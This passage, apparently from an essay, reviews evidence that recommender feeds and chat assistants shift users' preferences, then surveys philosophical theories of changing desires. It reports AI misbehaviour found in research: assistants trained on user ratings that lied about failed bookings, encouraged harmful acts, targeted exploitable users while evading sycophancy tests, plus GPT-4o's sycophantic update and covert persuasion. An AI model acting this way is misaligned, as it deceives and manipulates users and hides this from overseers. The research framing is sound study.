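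The system therefore gets misleading data. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars, but the app predicts 4. If the average effect applies, the viewer reports 3.35, and the app records an error of 0.65 instead of 1, so it looks more accurate than it is. This particular loop should weaken with repetition, though. If the app predicted 3.35 for the next similar programme, the viewer would report about 3.12, and both numbers would keep getting closer to 3.

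Leaving out predicted ratings seems to avoid the bias. When the researchers showed people a list of top recommendations without predicted ratings, they found no discernible bias in the preferences people reported afterwards. Showing the predictions as graphics instead of numbers reduced the bias but did not remove it.

### What people want

Liu and colleagues also measured participants' opinions roughly a week before the session and immediately after it. Most effects of slanted recommendations were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. A fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the difference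 had no detectable effect on their opinions. The experiments were large enough to detect quite small effects, so the results count against the idea that YouTube radicalises most people quickly, but they can't rule out slow change or large effects on a few people.

Longer experiments on real feeds have given mixed results. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. The change altered the political content these users saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did find an effect in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model reordered the users' feeds to show more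 or fewer posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. According to Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, the shifts in polarisation were as large as those that had previously taken at least three years. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, since it depends on how slowly polarisation had been changing.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects of a whole feed algorithm. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people, roughly a quarter of whom had already been using the chronological feed. The table shows the effects of switching feeds, in percentage points, compared with people who kept the feed they had.

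| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how polarised their feelings about the parties were. Of these outcomes, policy priorities come closest to measuring what people want. Views about Trump and Zelensky may reflect new information as much as new preferences.

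Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people followed while the algorithm was on. It promoted conservative posts, and some users began to follow conservative activists. These users kept following the activists after the algorithm was off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. This would also help explain why the Meta study found no effect, since its participants had already used an algorithmic feed for years.

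However, the two columns cover different kinds of users. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so most people on the chronological feed had probably chosen it, and they may have reacted differently to the algorithm for other reasons. Random assignment makes the results within each column reliable, but not the comparison between columns.

It is also unclear whether the lasting effect was on people's tastes or only on their settings. People may keep following an account out of habit or neglect after they would no longer choose it. The *Digital Addiction* experiment gives better evidence that what people want can change, because people who had been paid to cut down still used social media less after the payments stopped. A similar test on X would be to clear everyone's list of followed accounts at the end of the seven weeks, offer both groups the same suggestions, and see whom they chose to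 follow.

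## Chat assistants trained on human ratings

In RLHF, raters usually judge single exchanges, while people may use the trained assistant every day for months. This can cause snapshot error. An answer that looks harmless by itself can also be part of a harmful series. In their paper on the lessons of social media, Li and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may acknowledge the user's distress, offer a plausible interpretation and break no rules. But over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and keep supplying them, until the user finds it hard to consider any others. A rater who saw only one reply would have no reason to mark it down.

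Using a chat assistant for a long time could change a person's opinions, such as how trustworthy they think their friends are. It could make them attached to the assistant, so that they would be sad to lose it. It could also change what they want, so that they prefer to take a problem to a chatbot instead of a friend. These changes can occur separately. For example, someone can grow attached to an assistant without adopting any of its opinions, or be persuaded by it and never want to use it again.

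### A month with a warmer or colder assistant

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how a month of regular conversations with an AI assistant affects people. They varied how much *relationship-seeking* behaviour the assistant showed, such as joking, expressing emotions, claiming to have had its own experiences and showing a personal interest in the user.

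They controlled this behaviour with a *steering vector*. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers trained another list of numbers, v, which makes replies more relationship-seeking when added to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + λv

The multiplier, λ, controls how strongly the model is steered. The trial used five values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The assistant, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, was warmest at 1, cold and formal at −1, and behaved as usual at 0. Steering is harder for users to override than a written instruction to be warm, though the instruction would have been simpler. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models following written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking,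 while the steered model moved by less than 0.25.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to the assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five levels. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or government policy, and whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one session with an assistant and answered further questions roughly a month later.

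### Less liking, more attachment

The table compares people who had a warm assistant (λ above 0) with those who had a cold one (λ below 0). All outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the first conversation was | 11 |
| How engaging the twentieth conversation was | 4 |
| How helpful the assistant was, over the month | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the assistant | 10.3 |
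| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Seeing the assistant as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |

The warm assistants' ratings for being engaging fell by 0.17 points per session, while the cold assistants' rose by 0.19. Together, these trends account for almost all of the drop in the difference between them from 11 points to 4. A developer who compared the assistants only on first conversations would have expected a difference nearly three times as large as the one a month later.

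Attachment, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of each week rose by about 1.9 points a week across the whole trial, and faster with warmer assistants. Most of the increase came in the final week. On the last Friday, participants were about to lose the assistant for good, so some of the rise may reflect that loss rather than a bond that had been growing all month. But people with cold assistants faced the same loss, so it can't by itself explain why people with warm ones were sadder. The feeling of being understood declined in every group, and faster with warmer assistants.

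The 5.8-point difference in future companionship, which accounts for what people said before the trial, is the closest the trial came to measuring a change in what people wanted. But it could partly reflect new information, because people with a warm assistant had a better chance to find out what AI companionship is like.

Among people who had only one session, the warm assistant made no significant difference to this wish a month later (1.3 points). Repeated sessions may create the wish, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them. The two groups also answered at different times, one right after the last of many conversations and the other a month after its only one, so recent contact could explain some of the difference.

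The same caution applies to a behavioural test at the end of each study, in which participants could finish at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant. After a month, 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. The assistant's warmth made no significant difference on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

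### How many people wanted it more and liked it less?

Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend for each participant. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable the participant found the assistant, and wanting by how sad the participant felt when the week's conversations ended. This is a looser definition of wanting than in incentive-sensitisation theory, where it means a desire triggered by cues.

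Liking and wanting the assistant both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the assistant more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency.

The 23% figure alone isn't evidence that wanting tends to separate from liking. Wanting rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%. If the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown the dependency pattern, more than the 23% who did. The researchers also classified people only by whether each trend went up or down, so a tiny change counted as much as a large one.

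The randomised comparison is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm assistant instead of a cold one. Between warm, emotional conversations and cold ones about policy, the difference was about one more for every 11. This suggests warmth caused a small part of the 23%.

A warmer assistant did not detectably improve people's psychosocial health over the month. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combined measures such as anxiety and well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The estimated effect on social health, which covered loneliness and social contact, was 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10). People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm assistant, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than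 those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

These results rule out large average effects over four weeks. They provide less evidence about people who are already vulnerable or who talk to an assistant for hours a day.

### Why more warmth isn't always more appealing

A *dose-response curve* shows how an outcome changes with the strength of a treatment. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves of this form:

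outcome = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³

For engagement and attachment, b was positive while c and d were negative. As an invented example, suppose a is 60, b is 8, c is −3 and d is −5.

| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 54.0 | 55.9 | 60.0 | 62.6 | 60.0 |

At first, the bλ term dominates, so more warmth raises the outcome. Near the top of the range, the two negative terms grow quickly and cancel the gain. In the trial, engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked around 0.5. The researchers suggest that stronger displays of emotion, or claims to have lived a life, seem wrong coming from a machine. The trial tested only five levels, so it can't locate the peak exactly.

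The curve limits how warm a developer would want to make an assistant, but it does little to prevent attachment. A developer who kept adding warmth for as long as users rated each version higher would stop at about the level that produces the most attachment. Commercial models may be near that level. The researchers used another language model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, and found that it had increased over the period. The typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28.

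Increasing λ also made the model more *sycophantic*, that is, more inclined to flatter users or agree with them. In tests over a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore be due to agreement.

### Where people take their problems

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether using an assistant changes how people relate to each other. It describes five studies, one lasting three weeks, with 3,075 participants in total. By the end of the three weeks, users were almost as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic assistant as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between response styles,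 most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

A shorter study suggests that regular use matters more than personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, another used one that had a profile of them based on a questionnaire, and the third used one that had no personal information. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to take its advice as the days passed. Personalisation made no difference to how fast closeness grew.

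Participants whose chatbot either had a memory or had no personal information about them also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot used the questionnaire remained about as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that drawing on a bank of survey answers makes a chatbot seem more like a machine and less like a substitute for a person. But every group used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how comfort would have changed without one. Thinking about difficult relationships for five days might itself have made people less comfortable asking anyone for advice.

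People also differ in how they respond. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) describes a four-week randomised experiment that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025. Emotional dependence and problematic use varied with the type of conversation and with whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more socially attractive, tended to become more dependent. Unlike the effects of voice and conversation type, this is a correlation, but it suggests that an average effect can hide larger effects on some users.

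### Training on a thumbs-up

None of these experiments trained an assistant on its users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users to study what such training might do, because trying it on real people would have been expensive and perhaps unethical. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small safety-trained model. They then repeatedly collected conversations, had another language model give each one a simulated user rating, and trained the assistant to produce more of what scored well.

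The assistant learned harmful behaviour in all four settings they tried:

- In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted approval for things such as drug use or violence.
- When a booking failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the risks.
- On political questions, it agreed with even extreme views.

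Only the third setting closely resembles the influence incentives in the theory. In it, users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the assistant got higher ratings by changing what they did. The researchers acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic. In the therapy setting, the simulated users already wanted approval, and the assistant learned to supply it, which is bad for them but doesn't require changing their preferences.

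The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and give them that encouragement, while treating almost everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained assistant and the original model.

The remedies were unreliable. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. But in the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

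These were small models by today's standards, and the researchers wrote the rules that made some simulated users reward harm. The experiment shows that models can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

### The GPT-4o update

A few months later, a similar signal contributed to a failure in a real product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

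The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An invented example shows how this can change the outcome. Suppose a frank reply scores 3 on the main signal and 1 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 2 and 3. If w is the weight on user ratings, the totals are

frank reply: 3 + w

flattering reply: 2 + 3w

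Training favours the frank reply until w exceeds 0.5, and then it favours flattery, even if the main signal stays the same. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It names user ratings as a likely contributor, but other changes, including one to how the model used memory, may also have contributed.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions. Two days later, it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

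OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help when an assistant's appeal fades, as it did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. It would help less with attachment, since someone who has come to depend on an assistant may also report being satisfied with it.

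The episode confirms that real users' ratings can help push a model towards harmful agreement. It isn't evidence that the model changed what those users wanted, because OpenAI's account covers only how the model behaved and how people rated it.

### Do people approve of replies that weaken their judgement?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They used automated classifiers to find conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In one pattern, users asked Claude to write every message they sent to a romantic interest, including the emojis and when to send it, and seemed to send what Claude wrote. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind of severe case, in which a user might come to hold false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the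 1.5 million conversations they analysed.

They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern was different when there were signs that the harm had actually happened:

- Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings.
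- Ratings were well below average when users' value judgements or actions seemed to have been distorted.

Regret probably explains this difference. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me", whereas people find it harder to notice their own false beliefs. But the researchers often relied on such expressions of regret to identify distorted actions, so the low ratings in those cases are partly a result of the method.

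Ratings therefore seem to be a poor warning of this kind of harm, at least until the user recognises it. However, only some users rate conversations, and the data can't show whether the same people would have preferred a reply that left more of the judgement to them. Sharma and colleagues also point out that people may really want to defer to an assistant. Without knowing what users valued beforehand, nobody can tell from a transcript whether Claude changed those values.

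The researchers also tested whether a reward model would reinforce the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite replies that weaken a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model to pick the best reply from larger and larger samples. If the model favoured harmful replies, it should have picked them more often as the samples grew. The rate barely changed, so the model did little to worsen or correct the problem. It was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why, unlike the raw ratings, it didn't favour harmful replies.

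### How far covert argument moves opinion

If an assistant can make people more attached to it, it might seem able to change their politics just as easily. The best evidence so far suggests that this is much harder to do unnoticed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and paid American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

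- For eight weeks, the first group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The second group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third also used an ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the covert arguments and 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point estimate is not statistically significant by itself (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

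The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The researchers chose basic income because it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money, yet after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it. They then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the argument.

Lack of exposure can't explain the whole gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who met the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on those who met the argument because of their group:

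0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing may also matter, because people in the open group answered immediately after their conversation, while many in the covert group had last seen the argument days or weeks before.

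A separate test suggests that a chatbot's effect on people's opinions can last. Earlier in the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view of it to some and a balanced view to others. The favourable view moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The main obstacle to covert persuasion therefore seems to be getting people to discuss the subject with the chatbot for long enough.

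Velez and colleagues also found that the covert group was slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably lose more users. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive or slant its answers on many subjects at once.

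This limit on opinion change doesn't apply to attachment. A chatbot can argue about basic income only when the subject comes up, which happened in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, but it can be warm in every reply. When Velez and colleagues generated covert and openly persuasive replies to the same messages, a reward model scored the covert ones 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on ratings may therefore make an assistant less likely to lecture people about politics and more likely to show the moderate warmth that made people in the British trial most attached.

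## Which of a person's changing desires should count

Someone who talks to a warm chat assistant for a month may end up wanting AI companionship they didn't want at the start. Whether the month was good for them depends partly on whether we go by their earlier or later desires. Philosophers have mostly approached this question through *desire-fulfilment theories* of well-being, on which a person's life goes better the more their desires are fulfilled. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, compares several versions, which give very different answers when desires change.

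### Present desires only

The simplest rule is to go by what the person wants now. The best argument for it is that people don't usually make their ideals conditional on still holding them later. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) gives the example of wanting to be honest in later life, even if one has become dishonest by then.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) retells Parfit's story about a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, and makes his wife promise not to let him cancel it, even if he later asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to let him cancel it. Parfit thought she should refuse, and many people would agree.

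The main objection is that this rule doesn't protect the later self. If a twenty-year-old smoker doesn't care at all about being ill at sixty, the rule gives them no reason to stop. A defender can reply that most young people do want their later selves to be well. But the older person's protection still depends on how much the younger one cares.

A person's present desires also change over time. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. An assistant that followed her present desires would first agree to refuse such requests, then order the food anyway.

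### Adding up every desire

An obvious correction is to count all the desires a person has over their life. Parfit calls a theory *summative* if it adds a positive number for each fulfilled desire and a negative number for each unfulfilled one, with larger numbers for stronger desires. This approach is attractive because it gives no moment special treatment, so the illness at sixty counts as fully as today's cigarette.

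Parfit's best-known objection uses an imaginary drug. Someone injects you with it, and after that you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire becomes painful only if it goes unfulfilled for an hour, and you have enough of the drug to last your whole life. The injections give you no pleasure and have no other effects. You would rather not be addicted, but this wish is much weaker than the morning craving.

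Suppose you satisfy one craving a day, each with a strength of 10, and your unmet wish to be free of the addiction subtracts 2 a day. A year on the drug then adds 365 × (10 − 2) = 2,920 to your total desire satisfaction, so the person who injected you has made you better off. Parfit finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree, because you have gained only a need and the means of meeting it.

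Parfit shows that we can't solve this problem by ignoring desires that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in agony wants the pain to stop, but would also prefer not to have that desire. If the desire didn't count, the agony wouldn't be bad for them.

A sum of satisfied desires over a whole life must also include desires the person has given up. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit recalls that when he was young he wanted most of all to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He asks whether that desire gives him a reason to write poems now that it is gone. If duration counts as well as strength, thirty years of wanting to be a poet could outweigh two years of wanting something else, which few people would accept.

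But dropping past desires means no longer treating all times alike, which was the appeal of the sum. Anyone who ignores a desire because it is past needs another reason to give future desires the same weight as present ones.

### Desires about a life as a whole

Parfit thought it more plausible to count only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. In the drug case, you would prefer not to become addicted, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured. A global theory decides the case by these preferences alone. It doesn't count the morning cravings separately, because you already considered them when forming your view of the life that contains them.

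Global theories also avoid a strange result about long lives. Suppose you could have fifty excellent years, each worth 100, or a life of small pleasures in which each year is worth 1. On a summative theory, the second life is better if it lasts more than 5,000 years. Most people would probably prefer the first life, and on a global theory that preference determines which life is better for them.

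But a person's global preferences can be bizarre or cruel, even when they know all the facts. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and adds that the man could have done important mathematics instead. Someone else might most want a life of hurting other people as much as possible without being caught. A global desire theory implies that these lives are best for the people who want them. One response is an *objective list* theory, on which things such as knowledge and developing one's abilities are good for people whether they want them or not.

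The drug case is easy for a global theory because you object to the addiction both before and after it begins. But if the drug also made you glad to be an addict, your global preference after the addiction began would conflict with the one you had before.

Parfit discusses a milder conflict, between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. Suppose you would never regret either choice. If having no regrets made the chosen evening better, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. Parfit therefore compares how glad you would be about each choice. If you would be very glad to have read the play but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, reading gives you the better evening.

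### Judging each life by the person who leads it

*Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist, 2006) discusses a harder case. You are considering marriage, and you know that if you marry you will prefer being single, and if you stay single you will prefer being married. The table uses numbers from Bykvist's 2007 article. A positive number means you favour a life, and a negative number means you dislike it.

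| | Your attitude to married life | Your attitude to single life |
|---|---|---|
| If you marry | −2 | 0 |
| If you stay single | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist's rule is to judge each life only by the attitude you would have while leading it. You would give marriage −2 while married and single life 6 while single, so by this rule you should stay single. The 8 you would give marriage while single doesn't count, because it isn't your attitude while married.

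The best argument for the rule comes from a case in which you would be indifferent between the two lives whichever one you led. Suppose that in the first life you would rate both lives at −20, and in the second you would rate both at 20. You would hate the first life and love the second, so it seems absurd to call them equally good for you.

The rule can favour a life that you would rank lower whichever life you led. An example from Pettigrew makes this seem less odd. On one menu, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. On the other, you take a pill that makes you hate both, but hate chocolate slightly less, and then you get the chocolate. You will prefer chocolate whichever menu you choose, but the first menu is clearly better.

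Dennis McKerlie objects that regret matters too. Someone can be satisfied with their career and still deeply regret never having written the book they had in mind. Bykvist replies that a person's attitude to their life as a whole already includes how they feel about living with the regret, so it would be a mistake to count the regret again.

A more serious worry is that the rule favors whatever makes people easiest to please. Alone, it implies that Bob, in the example by Carroll and colleagues, is better off as a conspiracy theorist, since he gives that life the higher scores. Bykvist avoids this by assuming that only suitable desires count, such as those that are rational, autonomous and authentic. That may well exclude the influenced Bob's desires, but then the result depends mostly on the test of autonomy. Bykvist also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible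 life, so the rule doesn't settle conflicts between someone's earlier and later desires.

### Averaging over past, present and future selves

Pettigrew addresses those disputes directly, by treating a person as a collective made up of their selves at different times. The present self makes the decisions, rather like the chief executive of a company, but has to act for all of them. When the outcome of each option is certain, the rule is

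value of an option = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here Uᵢ is how much the self at time i would value the outcome, and the weights α add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the present self averages over the possibilities using its own probabilities.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She doesn't much like the conformity of police work, but she knows that police training tends to change people's values, so she would probably come to like it.

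| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With equal weights, the police job is worth 7.3 and the conservation job 6. If Aneri's future self as a police officer gets a weight of 0.2, the police job is worth 5.2 and Aneri should choose conservation. The two jobs are equal in value when that weight is 0.25.

As with Bob's scores, adding these scores makes sense only if they are on a common scale. If the future officer's 18 were worth no more than the present Aneri's 6, the police job would lose even with equal weights.

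Pettigrew argues that you don't have to give all your selves equal weight, though doing so seems fair. Suppose you live in an oppressive society, which you value at 2, and could work to make it slightly freer, which all your selves would value at 3. With equal weights, you should give up and learn to love the oppression if your future self would come to value the society as it is at more than 5. Pettigrew calls this monstrous, and suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from your present ones, and perhaps also to selves with whom you share fewer memories and beliefs.

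A person's past desires can deserve some weight because of the sacrifices she made for them. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician and gave up time with friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. Her earlier work won her the university place, so Pettigrew thinks she owes her past self some consideration, much as a student might owe something to a grandmother who gave up a great deal for her education. On this view, past desires can count, but they don't prevail merely because they lasted a long time. But the sacrifices don't show that joining a band would now be good for Blandine, so what she owes her past self may be a moral matter separate from her well-being.

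The weights given to different selves remain the weak point. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates the problem with a case from the book. Fernando can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He now wants to make the promise, but knows that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to selves whose values are similar to his present ones favours the promise, which seems right.

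Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it would be reasonable to give Fernanda's later self more weight because its values are morally better, and Pettigrew's theory allows that too. The theory therefore helps people organise such a decision but often doesn't settle it. Anyone who sets the weights for someone else is choosing which of that person's selves to favour.

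### Desires that adjust to what is available

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have without noticing why, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called these *adaptive preferences* and distinguished them from deliberately training oneself to want less, as Epicurus recommended. A change in circumstances may reveal whether a preference is adaptive. If someone prefers the country while living there, the city after moving to it, and the country again after moving back, their preferences are probably adapting to their options. If they had learned from experience that they liked the city more, they would be more likely to still prefer it after moving back.

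Elster criticized the idea that a good society is one that satisfies people's wants. If people's wants shrink to fit their options, a government could satisfy a larger share of them by taking options away.

Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and sex discrimination in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma, one of the women in the book, carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for many years. Men earned more and had chances of promotion that women lacked, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum concluded that satisfying people's desires is not enough, and that societies should secure for everyone a list of basic capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings.

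The usual objection is that this lets outsiders overrule people about their own lives. Nussbaum answers that people should have the capabilities but remain free not to use them. It is also risky to infer what people want from their not complaining. A worker in Jayamma's position might want equal pay very much but see no point in asking for it.

Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational. A dancer whose injury ends her career may come to love teaching, and it would be perverse to tell her that this doesn't count because she would still be dancing if she could. Bruckner separates good cases from bad ones by whether the person endorses the preference. This works well for the dancer, but less well when the adaptation goes deep enough to change what people endorse, which is what worried Nussbaum.

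Sometimes people adapt on purpose. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), the economist Douglas Bernheim and three co-authors model people who choose the worldview by which they will judge their experiences. In simplified form, a person considering a new worldview judges a future by

(1 − λ) × its value by the current worldview + λ × its value by the new one

The weight λ represents what the paper calls *mindset flexibility*. Suppose a violinist who is losing her hearing rates a quiet life of gardening at 2 under her present outlook, but would rate it at 8 under an outlook she could adopt. If λ is 0.5, she judges that life to be worth 5 with the new outlook, so adopting the outlook looks worthwhile. If λ is 0, she judges it to be worth 2 under either outlook, so she has no reason to change.

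This has the same form as the projection-bias formula, but λ describes a trait rather than a mistake. The formula helps explain why some people come to terms with a loss while others refuse to, but not when they should. A worker with a high λ could talk herself into liking an exploitative job, and the formula would describe this in the same way as coming to terms with a loss.

### Creating a desire in order to satisfy it

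Christoph Fehige's *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) proposed a more radical answer to cases like Parfit's drug. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. We have created a desire and satisfied it, but it is hard to see what good we have done her. Fehige concluded that satisfying a desire matters only because it prevents frustration. On this view, known as *antifrustrationism*, a satisfied desire is worth the same as no desire at all, and a frustrated one counts as a loss.

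This view handles the drug case well. Satisfying the cravings adds nothing, and the drug frustrates your wish not to be an addict, so it makes your life worse. The view also supports Galbraith's suspicion of producers who create the wants they satisfy.

The strongest objection is that antifrustrationism implies a desire can make a person worse off but never better off. Someone with a thousand fulfilled desires and one small disappointment ends up below zero, so they would be better off taking a pill that removed all their desires and left them at zero. For the same reason, it would be better for a person never to exist than to have a wonderful life with one unfulfilled wish. Fehige was prepared to accept conclusions of this kind about creating people, but most of us would take them as a reason to reject the theory.

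Bykvist distinguishes favouring something from merely disliking its absence, which suggests a more moderate view. Most people want not to have a headache, but only because they dislike having one, not because they feel positively about its absence. Giving someone a new wish of this kind and then fulfilling it doesn't benefit them. It is different if they come to favour something, by taking pleasure in it or seeing it in a good light. A person who learns to love opera and goes often has gained more than the absence of frustration, whereas Kate has gained very little unless the red tree delights her.

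### Which changes are acceptable

All these theories have a problem when the standard itself is the product of something dubious. We could instead ask directly whether a change in someone's desires was acceptable. There are three common tests for this.

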